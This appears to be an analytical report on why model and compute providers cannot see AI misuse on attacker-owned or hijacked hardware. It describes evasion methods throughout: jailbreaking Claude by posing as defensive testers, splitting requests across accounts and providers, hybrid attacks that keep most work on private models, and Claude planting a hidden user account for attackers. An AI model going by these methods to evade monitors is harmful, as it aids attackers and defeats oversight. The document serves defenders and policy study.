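# Detecting AI misuse on adversary-owned compute: why providers cannot see it and what defenders can do instead

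## Who can see how an AI model is being used

AI misuse detection means finding out when someone uses an AI model for a harmful purpose, such as fraud or breaking into computer networks. Companies that run models for the public do much of this work, since every customer request reaches their machines. Cloud firms that rent out processors can do some of it too, but with less information. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer sends no requests to either. What outsiders can learn about a model's use therefore depends largely on who controls the machine that runs it.

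### Weights, training and inference

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple, connected calculating units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection, and a large model can have hundreds of billions of weights. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone who has the files can copy them, run the model and alter it.

Training sets a model's weights. A developer feeds the network an enormous number of examples, and software adjusts the weights when the network gets something wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the main stage of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Inference means running the trained model,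 as when a user sends a prompt and the model produces an answer. This takes far less hardware, so people who could never train a leading model may still be able to run one if somebody gives them the weights.

Developers also use fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on fewer examples. It can, for example, make a model better at reading X-rays or teach it to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model to remove those refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that people have already done this to thousands of text models.

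An AI agent is a model plus software that lets it act. The model outputs a step, such as opening a file or running a program. The software carries out the step and sends the result back to the model, which then outputs the next one. The model's inputs and outputs therefore form a running record of what the agent is doing, and whoever operates the machine the model runs on may be able to read that record to detect misuse.

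The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people use the model through the developer's website or programming interface. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines "open-weight" more strictly, also requiring a full description of the model's design and enough code to run it on any input. People often call the same models "open source", a looser term, although most of these releases leave out the training data.

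A developer can withdraw a closed model. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI released an update to the model in April 2025, learned from outside testers that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. It could stop offering the files, but the copies already on other people's machines would keep working.

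### Five ways to run a model

A company that hosts an open-weight model can still see how it is used. When the cloud company Ubicloud compared several models, it accessed two open-weight ones through hosted services: DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own service in China, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra through Together.ai, an American hosting company. In both cases the host's servers received the prompts, as they would have with a closed model.

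The table below covers two kinds of company. A model provider runs a model for customers and can read or classify what they send. A compute provider rents out processors and usually sees each customer's usage and bill, but not the content.

| Arrangement | Who can see prompts and outputs | Who sees only resource use and billing | Who knows the user's identity | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
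| Closed model through its developer's service | The developer | Any cloud firm that rents processors to the developer; it sees the developer's total use | The developer, if the account details are true | The developer |
| Open-weight model through a hosting company | The hosting company | Any cloud firm that rents processors to the host | The hosting company, if the account details are true | The hosting company, from its own service only |
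| Open-weight model on rented processors | The user alone, in normal operation | The compute provider | The compute provider, if the account details are true | The compute provider |
| Open-weight model on hardware the user owns | The user alone | Nobody, apart from an electricity supplier that sees total power | Nobody through the model's use; a chip seller may know the buyer | Nobody, short of seizing or disabling the machine |
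| Open-weight model on hijacked compute | The attacker, and the machine's owner if the owner keeps logs | The owner, and any cloud firm that hosts the machine | Usually nobody; the records name the victim | The owner or the cloud firm, once either notices |

A model provider sees only what the customer types and what the model returns. A request to explain a piece of code looks much the same whether the customer means to repair the code or attack it. The provider can still act on what it sees. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists monitoring, rate limits and account closures among the provider's powers, and says that a developer can no longer see how people use a model once it releases the weights. That concession comes partly from people at a company with an interest in open release, since some of the team work at Z.AI, the Chinese developer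 of the open-weight GLM models.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that monitoring, automatic filters and user bans all require control over access to the model. A hosting company controls access only to its own copy. It can monitor a customer and close the account, but the customer can then move to another host or download the same weights.

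*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) gives the fullest account of what providers of rented processors can see, based on interviews with compute providers and on their privacy policies. Providers already collect customers' names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses. They know which hardware a customer requested and for how many hours. They record power consumption and traffic between machines, and some also record how hard each chip is working. They do not normally keep or inspect customers' code and data, and they design their services this way because customers want confidentiality.

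A provider can infer something about a customer's activity from the computing load alone. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites a classifier that distinguished AI workloads with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, though researchers in such studies mostly ran the workloads themselves, under more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data centre. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would show only that a customer is running a language model, not whether the model is serving as a shop's customer-service assistant or as an agent inside somebody else's network. For the same reason, the provider can easily close an account but cannot block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

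Account details are also easier to fake than a bill for processor time. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that a customer turned away by one provider can spread the work across several others, or several countries. Ansari considers billing and usage records a form of monitoring that governments could use today, but these records cover only each provider's own machines, not hardware on a customer's premises.

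### Owned, rented and stolen machines

Provider-based detection means finding misuse from what a model provider or compute provider can observe about its customers. A model provider can see the content of requests, while a compute provider can see only identity, payment and compute load.

Adversary-owned compute means processors that the attacker, or a state or group protecting the attacker, owns and operates. The definition includes protectors because the attacker may not administer the machines. A government hacker, for example, may well use a data-centre machine that a colleague administers. That colleague may see every prompt, but this doesn't help the victim because the colleague does not intend to tell anyone.

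Renting compute with encryption is different from owning it. Some processors support confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data encrypted in memory and shielded from the rest of the machine. The compute provider's staff then cannot read the data by inspecting the machine, even under a court order. The provider still has the account, the payment record and the usage figures, and it can end the rental. Confidential computing may even help oversight. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that customers could use it to prove a fact about their work to a provider or regulator without revealing the rest.

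Hijacked compute means processors or model servers that an attacker uses without the owner's permission. Many of the known openings involve Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from that machine, but it does not require a password, so if the owner opens it to the internet without adding protection, anyone who finds it can use it. The security company Sysdig describes such a server, which has no usage quota or billing, as "unmetered and unattributed."

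SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found about 175,000 exposed Ollama machines in 130 countries over 293 days. Fewer were available to an attacker at any one moment, because more than a third of the machines were seen only once. A core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. Consumer and other fixed-line networks held 56% of the machines. A commercial cloud firm can disable an exposed machine in its cloud, but there may be no company with the authority to disable one in somebody's home.

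An exposed server has not necessarily been hijacked. A scan by the security company Rapid7 on 10 November 2026 comes closer to measuring hijacking. KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) reports that 4,209 of the 7,675 open Ollama servers in the scan, or 54.8%, showed signs of outside access, such as models that had come from an unfamiliar address. Strangers had probably accessed these servers, but the traces do not show what they wanted the models for, and some may only have been checking whether the servers were open.

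Security firms use the word "LLMjacking" for any unauthorised use of someone else's language models, and Sysdig's definition covers both stolen login details and exposed servers. The two can feel alike to the victim. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands. But misuse of a stolen account is still visible to the company hosting the models. Business Standard (2026) recounts a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker took over a customer's cloud identity in May 2026 and sent nearly 200,000 requests to hosted models in two minutes. The hosting service received every prompt and could see a burst of activity quite unlike the customer's usual pattern. When a thief takes over a private model server, no such company receives the prompts.

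### One task in all five arrangements

Suppose that someone sets an agent to probe a shipping company's network for weak points without the company's permission. The agent does the same things in each version of this example, but the model runs on a different machine.

If the agent uses a closed model through its developer's service, the developer's servers handle the instructions, each step the model proposes and each result that comes back from the shipping company's network. The developer can link all of this to an account, and can stop the agent partway through by closing that account. If the shipping company later reports the break-in, the developer can search its records from the time of the break-in.

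If the agent instead runs on an open-weight model at a hosting company, the host has the transcript and the account, provided that it keeps logs. The organisation that trained the model has no records to search, though it may know the most about how people abuse it.

When an attacker runs a model on rented processors, the transcript stays on a machine that the attacker administers and can wipe. The compute provider has a name, a payment method and a record of steady use, all of which could belong to any of thousands of honest customers, so it has little reason to suspect anything while the agent is running. Its records may become useful afterwards. If the agent connected to the shipping company directly from the rented machine, the company's logs contain an internet address that the provider can match to an account. The provider could still do this if the rented machine's memory were encrypted.

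When the attacker owns the hardware, there is no account or invoice to examine either. A chip seller may have a record of the sale, but it is perhaps years old and in a middleman's name, and it contains nothing about the shipping company. The remaining evidence is in the shipping company's own logs, because the agent still has to connect to the network it is probing. An IP address in those logs may lead to the attacker's internet connection, or only to another machine the attacker used to route the traffic.

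When an attacker uses a model on a hijacked server, some of the traces that would otherwise be lost remain with the server's owner, who is not looking for them. These may include a log of the prompts, a higher electricity bill or an unfamiliar model in the server's list. If the server is in a commercial cloud, the cloud firm's records name the owner as the customer, so an investigator who starts from those records will find a second victim. The owner can end the agent's access by closing the server to the internet, and the attacker then needs another machine.

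## How model and compute providers detect misuse

A model provider can rarely identify an attacker from a single request. It gathers evidence about an account until it has enough to act, and in serious cases also warns victims and the authorities. Most public knowledge of this work comes from reports by Anthropic and OpenAI about accounts they have banned. The reports are detailed but cover only misuse the companies noticed, so nobody can use them to work out what share of misuse the companies catch.

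### From sign-up to a ban

Providers begin collecting evidence when someone opens an account, through details such as an email address, a payment card and an IP address. These details can matter much later. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. At least one email address behind the accounts had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

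A provider may ask for proof of identity later, when an account looks suspicious. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's systems can require it when they detect signs that a user is reselling access or working from a country Anthropic does not serve, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail the check. However, criminals have found ways around some identity checks. One group that Anthropic investigated sent people to imitation verification pages, which relayed their details to a real online service. The victims passed the service's real check, and the group took over their verified sessions.

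Once an account is active, providers examine its traffic with classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as permitted and prohibited. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic study, describes filters on the company's most capable models that block requests for ransomware or mass data theft as they arrive. Many other requests could come from either an attacker or a defender. Anthropic now sends the riskier ones through a verification programme so that security professionals can keep using the models in their work. Google also uses classifiers for its Gemini models, builds protections into the models, and closes accounts.

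Classifiers don't have to catch every harmful request. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, which dates from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, gives an example about biological weapons. The provider can afford to have people read only the most suspicious 0.1% of requests, and each harmful request from a skilled attacker has a 5% chance of being among them. If the attacker needs 100 such requests, the provider has about a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of catching at least one, after which it can ban the user and call the police.

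This calculation assumes that each request has an independent chance of being detected. An attacker who finds a wording that reliably evades the monitors would break that assumption. Redwood Research accepts that the plan would then fail, but hopes that bans will leave attackers too few attempts to find such a wording. The calculation also assumes a single account. If the attacker spreads the 100 requests evenly over ten accounts, each account has only a 40% chance of being caught. On average, the provider will catch four accounts, and the other six can continue unless the provider links them to those four.

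Redwood Research expects that monitoring for hacking can be less reliable than monitoring for biological weapons. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model would add to the harm mainly by making their labour cheaper. It might take 100,000 requests to cause $100 million of damage, though that figure is a rough guess and predates agents that can carry out most of a break-in themselves.

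Providers can detect some misuse only by looking at an account as a whole. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of ratings for the threat the user poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the whole risk zero. Adding them lets a provider flag someone who builds working malware even if it never learns of a victim.

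The number of attack techniques a user tried correlated only weakly with their risk score (0.27). Lateral movement, or moving from one machine to another inside a network, was a better indicator. The 54 users who used the model for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The scores partly reflect Anthropic's judgement of what is dangerous, and Guru and colleagues stress that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but better detection may explain some of the rise.

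Human investigators then try to establish who is behind the suspicious accounts and which accounts belong together. Users often reveal a good deal about themselves. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), some workers in a Cambodian romance scam asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts whose users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, asked for social media posts in English and hid their location. The users also asked ChatGPT to edit their own work reports. OpenAI concluded from this material that one group probably belonged to a private company working for provincial governments in China, but it could not establish which institution the other group worked for.

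Investigators sometimes need outside help. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks the Russian mercenary group. Investigators also have trouble measuring harm, because the main evidence is often what the users typed. The Cambodian scammers' messages suggested they were taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

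After a ban, the provider can warn the victims and share its findings. Anthropic's 2026 report includes indicators of compromise, traces such as domain names and internet addresses that other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic told Apple and Google how the developer of a network of fraudulent dating apps had hidden features from app-store reviewers. The company also uses its findings to improve its own classifiers.

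### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-documented example of this process began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

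The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to ordinary, freely available tools for testing network security. A human operator entered a target. The attackers' software then divided the operation into small technical jobs and assigned them to several copies of Claude, which scanned the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the operators got around this by claiming to work for security firms and telling Claude that the work was a defensive test.

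In one break-in, according to Anthropic's timeline, Claude worked for one to four hours, from the first scan to exploring the network from inside, while a human spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack. In a later database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human for five to twenty minutes.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the campaign. It based the estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, which at peak numbered in the thousands and arrived several per second. People chose the targets and decided when to break in, whether to use stolen passwords and what to take. Anthropic did not publish the logs behind its estimate, so outsiders cannot check it.

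Anthropic could see that far more text was going into Claude than coming out, which indicated that the model was analysing stolen data and not writing explanations for a human reader. It could also see Claude's notes on the services it had found, the passwords it had collected and the progress of each attack. Failures were visible too, as when Claude reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery.

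Each of the attackers' requests looked legitimate by itself, but Anthropic says that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* argues that the useful signal was in the sequence, as ordinary-looking steps led to wider coverage of a target, deeper access and more organised data collection. Irregular sells this kind of testing to AI companies, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but Anthropic's description of the campaign supports it.

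Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The ten days show how quickly the company could investigate, but Anthropic does not say how long the campaign had been running before detection. It says only that the deception gave the attackers enough time to launch it.

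The bans stopped the attackers from using Claude through those accounts, but did not remove the access they had already gained. In the database theft, Claude had created a hidden user account so that the attackers could return. There was also evidence that the operators had passed their access to other teams after the initial break-ins. Anthropic could not remove a hidden account from a victim's database, so the warnings to victims may have mattered as much as the bans.

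### What compute providers can add

A company that rents out processors would have seen almost none of this and had to infer what it could from billing records and machine measurements.

Billing records include chip-hours, the number of chips a customer rents multiplied by the hours of use. From these, a provider can work out the most computation the customer could have done. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to keep a running total for each customer and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold. Providers could do this without looking at customers' code or data.

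Electricity use is another clue, because training a large model draws a lot of power for a long time. Training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. But a climate simulation can produce a similar pattern, and Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based detector would raise a false alarm.

Network traffic helps providers distinguish training from inference. Machines that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data and have little reason to communicate with the outside world, while machines that serve a model to users receive requests and send answers all day. Classifiers that combine such measurements work well when customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Ansari adds that the classifiers become less accurate when a customer spreads training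 across several providers.

*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Lennart Heim and co-authors, proposes that governments use these companies as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. The providers would have four roles:

- **Securer:** protecting the AI systems on their machines from theft and tampering.
- **Record keeper:** storing information about customers and their computing use that regulators may need.
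- **Verifier:** checking who a customer is, what type of work the machines are doing and how much computing it takes.
- **Enforcer:** restricting or ending service when a customer breaks the rules.

Providers already do parts of this for commercial reasons, and a US executive order, since revoked, required identity checks on foreign customers. The proposal concentrates on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, so it would help a regulator looking for an undeclared training run much more than a company under attack by an AI agent. The training runs that concern the regulator are unusually large, but an agent's model may use no more computing than an honest customer's.

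### Work split across accounts and providers

Attackers can also divide their work so that no company sees all of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that the people OpenAI banned were increasingly using several companies' models. In the dating-app fraud that Anthropic uncovered in April 2026, Claude wrote the messages for more than 4,700 invented people, another company's model suggested replies for paid human workers, and a third model made the profile pictures. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation showed that the app's users were paying to talk to people who did not exist.

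Splitting work between accounts at one provider is easier still. Anthropic says that between May and July 2026, the Chinese company Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train its own models on them. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them before acting, instead of banning them one at a time. That can be difficult because a reseller may pass on unrelated requests through the same account. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

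Compute providers face the same problem when a customer splits up a training run. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) argue that providers could still detect the run by pooling their records. Fist also co-authored *Governing Through the Cloud*, and the newer paper builds on its claims about what providers can measure. "Structuring" is a banking term for breaking a large payment into small ones to stay below a reporting limit. An AI developer could run the parts of a training job one after another at different providers, or at the same time under several accounts. It could also try to disguise the job as something else, such as a weather forecast.

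The proposed method first measures each job's total number of operations, its operations per second and the speed of the connections between its machines. It classifies a job as training if it exceeds the limits on all three measures, and as potentially training if it exceeds any one of them. Seferis and Fist deliberately set the limit on total operations low. If the law requires a report at 10^26 operations, they would flag a job at 10^24, to help catch training runs split into smaller jobs.

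A second program adds up each customer's flagged jobs, combining those that ran one after another and those that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. For example, a developer might divide a run of 10^26 operations into 50 equal jobs. Each would use 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the reporting limit but still enough for a flag, and the total would trigger an inspection. Working slowly would not help much either. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit at roughly 10^18 operations per second, so that anyone who stayed below it would need three or four years to finish. They argue that the model would be out of date by then.

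Disguising a job has a similar drawback, since fake activity can add to the provider's measurements but cannot reduce the computing that training needs. One way to defeat the method, according to Seferis and Fist, is to train the parts almost independently so that little data passes between them. Researchers have already cut this traffic about 500-fold, but only for small models of up to a billion weights.

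Seferis and Fist support these claims with argument and did not test them on real records. The method also depends heavily on identifying customers correctly, because the second program starts from a customer's identity. If one developer uses 50 convincing false names, the pooled records will seem to describe 50 small customers. Renting large numbers of chips probably attracts more scrutiny than opening a chatbot account, but Alibaba's thousands of accounts suggest that a determined organisation can obtain many false identities.

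The method would also miss an attacker who only runs a model. Inference takes about two operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word, so a model with 100 billion weights could process five trillion tokens before it reached the limit of 10^24 operations. To catch this kind of user, model providers would need to pool different information, such as payment details, internet addresses and the names of targets. Anthropic shared its findings on the dating apps with the other AI companies involved, but only after discovering the fraud itself. Irregular wants AI companies, large organisations and governments to cooperate more regularly, since each may see only part of a campaign.

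### Four conditions for detection

Provider-based detection needs an observer other than the user, a useful signal, a way to link that signal to an identity, and the power to intervene. Any one of these can be missing even when the user depends entirely on someone else's machines.

Privacy commitments can limit what a provider sees. In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where it does not offer Claude. The platform hid their content by using a zero-data-retention service, which does not store customers' prompts and answers. Businesses with confidential data have good reasons to use such services, but they leave investigators little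 to read afterwards. Encrypted computing creates a similar difficulty for a compute provider that suspects misuse.

A provider may also see all of a user's requests and still not know their purpose. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to study and redesign toxins, largely with medical aims. The same work could lead to painkillers or poisons. Anthropic's classifier let most of it through by design, because the company had built it to stop novices from making known biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can reliably identify a user's intentions in such technical fields, and that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users.

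Account details do not identify an attacker who uses somebody else's account. Programs access a provider's models with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password and identifies the account. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media organisations for a month using only stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. Anthropic had the prompts and accurate account details, but those details identified the owners of the stolen keys.

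A ban stops working once the attacker regains access or can manage without the provider. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access to Claude within days of Anthropic's bans and was soon using new identities. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT only because the user later returned with status reports to edit. The reports suggested that the campaign was part of a wider effort that used AI models running on the operators' own systems.

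## The argument that self-hosting defeats provider detection

OpenAI found out about the campaign against Japan's prime minister because someone involved went back to ChatGPT for help with status reports. If that person had edited the reports on a locally run model, OpenAI would have had nothing to find. Self-hosting means running a model on machines that the user controls. The argument that it defeats provider-based detection has five premises:

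1. Provider-based detection needs an observer other than the user.
2. On adversary-owned compute, no model provider or compute provider is in a position to observe.
3. The attacker can obtain the weights of a model that is good enough for the job.
4. The attacker can obtain enough hardware to run it.
5. Nothing in the operation forces the attacker back to a provider.

If all five are true of an attacker, provider-based detection fails against that attacker.

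Someone who uses no provider is not a customer any provider can monitor, so detecting their misuse requires an outside observer by definition. The claim about adversary-owned compute is almost as secure, because an attacker who owns the machines does not rely on the companies that would otherwise handle the prompts or the bills. It assumes that the chips send no reports to their maker or to a government, though some researchers want to build monitoring into the hardware.

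Whether an attacker can get good enough weights and enough hardware, and avoid providers throughout, are empirical questions whose answers differ between attackers and change over time. On AISI's hacking tests, leading open-weight models in mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap may be smaller in other fields. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025 and found it 1.2 percentage points behind the company's leading closed model on questions about practical biology know-how. What counts as "good enough" also depends on the target, since an attacker doesn't need the best model to break into a small firm that hasn't updated its software for years.

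Self-hosting can remove a model's use entirely from providers' view, as a lawful example shows. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts how the company's response team used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. The team first tried hosted models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. It then finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), none of the attacker's data left the company's environment. The hosted providers had received some of this material and blocked it, but Z.AI, which had trained GLM 5.2, received none and would have been equally unaware of an attacker working with the same material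 on private machines.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that run entirely on their operator's hardware, describing the traces visible from outside as "close to zero". The operating system can record which files the agent opens and which programs it starts, but only someone with privileged access to the machine can read those records. The paper concerns AI systems that escape human control, not human attackers, and its analysis of infrastructure rests on published work and four expert interviews. Its conclusion still applies to human attackers, because the agent's motives do not affect who can see the machine.

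### The HACCA report and its three exceptions

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, discussed this loss of visibility in a March 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, or HACCAs. These AI systems would attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight, at the level of a sophisticated criminal group or possibly an intelligence agency. IAPS guessed that they might become feasible between 2028 and 2030 if trends continued. Its point about detection doesn't depend on that forecast, because someone who runs a much simpler model at home is just as hard for a provider to see.

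IAPS argues that developers can do a good deal to monitor attackers who use their hosted models, but that "this visibility disappears" when attackers build on open-weight or self-hosted models. Defenders must then look for other clues, such as unusual purchases of computing power. In a follow-up IAPS report that May, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) still described sophisticated attacks from an open model on private infrastructure as a "potential future".

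IAPS expects sophisticated operators to host their own models, because a provider can otherwise end the whole operation by closing an account. But it lists three situations in which attackers may still depend on a provider.

When no downloadable model is good enough, the attacker must use a closed model, choose an easier target or wait. The wait may be short. If the gap between closed and open-weight models stays at four to seven months, an attack that only a closed model can carry out in January will be possible with an open-weight model between May and August.

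Other attackers know of a suitable model but can't yet afford to run it. They may start with a hosted model, for example to help them acquire the computing power they need. This gives the provider a chance to catch them, but only until they move to a private server. Banning the account a week after that move changes little, though the old records may help investigators identify the person. Attackers may not need a hosted model even to get started. IAPS suggests that an operation could begin with a smaller model, use it to automate simple cybercrime and move to better hardware later.

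In a hybrid system, the attacker runs one model privately for most of the work and calls a stronger hosted model for difficult steps, such as writing a new exploit. The provider sees only those calls. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 through its sustained activity, but a hybrid attacker would keep most of that activity on the private model.

In Redwood Research's example about biological weapons, a provider was almost certain to catch at least one of 100 harmful requests. If the attacker sends only the five hardest, each with the same 5% chance of detection, and runs the other 95 on a private model, the provider's chance falls to about 23% (1 − 0.95^5). But the hardest requests may also be the most suspicious. If each of the five had a 30% chance of detection, the provider would catch at least one about 83% of the time. A careful attacker would therefore try to make them look innocent, perhaps with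 the private model's help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to experiment on because they are monitored.

Hybrid systems also leave traces on the network, since each call connects to a model provider's known internet address. The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* considered monitoring these connections practical today. But software developers now produce so much of the same traffic that only unusual volumes or timing would attract attention.

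### What "infeasible" means

Calling provider-based detection infeasible means that providers have no practical and reliable way to find an attacker for whom all five premises are true. Detection may still be possible if an accomplice talks or the attacker carelessly leaves a private model server open to the internet. People also go back to hosted models when they don't have to, as the person with the status reports did. Providers can take advantage of such mistakes but can't count on them.

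Monitoring is still useful even though some attackers can avoid it. Many people who might misuse a model lack the skill or the incentive to remove its safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the danger from those models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Other attackers are likely to stay with hosted services, where a provider can still catch them.

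Having to remove safeguards is a weak barrier by itself, because one capable team can do it and publish the modified model for everyone. *Signals in the Noise* cites an analysis of 8,608 collections of modified models on Hugging Face, with 43.1 million total recorded downloads. The modified models complied with 80% of unsafe prompts, compared with 19.2% for the originals. A beginner can download one in an afternoon, but will probably be limited to one small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

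Monitoring can also push attackers towards weaker tools. Someone who gives up a leading hosted model for fear of a ban loses access to its newest capabilities and has to maintain a server. But the provider can no longer see what that person is doing. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) makes a related argument against restricting access to open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, because activity will move from places that someone can audit to places with minimal oversight.

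Gomes gives good evidence that people evade restrictions, but it is weak evidence about attackers. In one survey, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The companies that ran those tools could still see this use, even when employers could not. Gomes also cites chip smuggling, which shows that some buyers will go to great lengths to get hardware. Neither example shows whether an attacker does more damage with a weaker model that nobody is watching or a stronger one that a provider might shut off.

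Providers may also be able to use what they learn from attackers they catch to help with those they can't see. Tse and colleagues suggest using patterns of abuse on hosted models to infer how people are misusing similar models they have downloaded. This could help defenders decide which methods to prepare for, though it would not identify anyone.

### Four test cases

The argument is about hardware that the attacker or a protector owns. Attackers can gain privacy in other ways, but different premises of the argument fail for each one.

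#### Rented encrypted servers

Confidential computing gives an attacker who rents hardware much of the privacy of owning it. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes encryption across up to eight chips. In the company's tests with Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, encryption reduced output by 1% to 7.5%, so an attacker would lose little speed.

Before the customer loads anything secret, the server provides an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about what it is or what it is running. The customer can use this to confirm that nobody has tampered with the machine, but it does not give the compute provider access to the customer's prompts.

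Here the attacker can get both the weights and the hardware, but the compute provider can still examine and close the attacker's account, so the premise that no provider can observe is false. The compute provider probably won't suspect anything without a tip from outside. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that providers could act on intelligence from law enforcement as well as on their own checks. It also suggests that they could commission reports on who really owns or controls their highest-risk customers. But that proposal concerns customers with enough compute for frontier AI, so someone renting a single eight-chip server may not attract such scrutiny.

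#### Hijacked servers

The owner of a hijacked server may be able to see far more than a cloud firm could. The security company Zenity Labs found this by leaving decoy model servers open to the internet. These servers keep no memory between requests, so the attacker's software must send the agent's instructions, tools and earlier conversation every time. One prompt in March 2026 ran to 140,000 characters and included a conversation directing the agent at a French auction site. Zenity had set up its servers to catch such traffic, but an ordinary owner who recorded incoming requests would have the same text.

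Someone other than the attacker can observe the model on a hijacked server, and detection fails mainly because that person isn't looking. The attacker may also struggle to find enough hardware. The most common models on the exposed servers SentinelLABS studied had between 8 and 14 billion weights, far fewer than the leading open-weight models. About 5,000 of the servers were both capable and dependable, with an average uptime of 87%. Even so, an attacker who relies on one of them can lose access whenever the owner changes a setting.

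#### A state's own data centre

The argument is strongest when a state runs the model in its own data centre. Any technicians who can read the prompts work for the attacker's side, so there is no independent observer. The state already has the hardware, and it may not need anyone to publish the weights. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China will match the new frontier models' hacking abilities in slightly less than a year, if it hasn't already.

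It is unclear whether such a state would still need a foreign provider. GTG-1002 used Claude in September 2025 even though Anthropic believes a state sponsored the group. Perhaps Claude was better than anything the group could run privately, or more convenient. If the reason was quality, it will weaken as models from outside the leading American companies improve.

#### Stolen closed weights

A developer can monitor all use of a closed model only while it controls every copy. A thief who moves the weights to private machines can use a leading model unmonitored, without waiting for an open-weight one to catch up. The thief still needs enough hardware for a model of that size and has to get it running without the developer's help.

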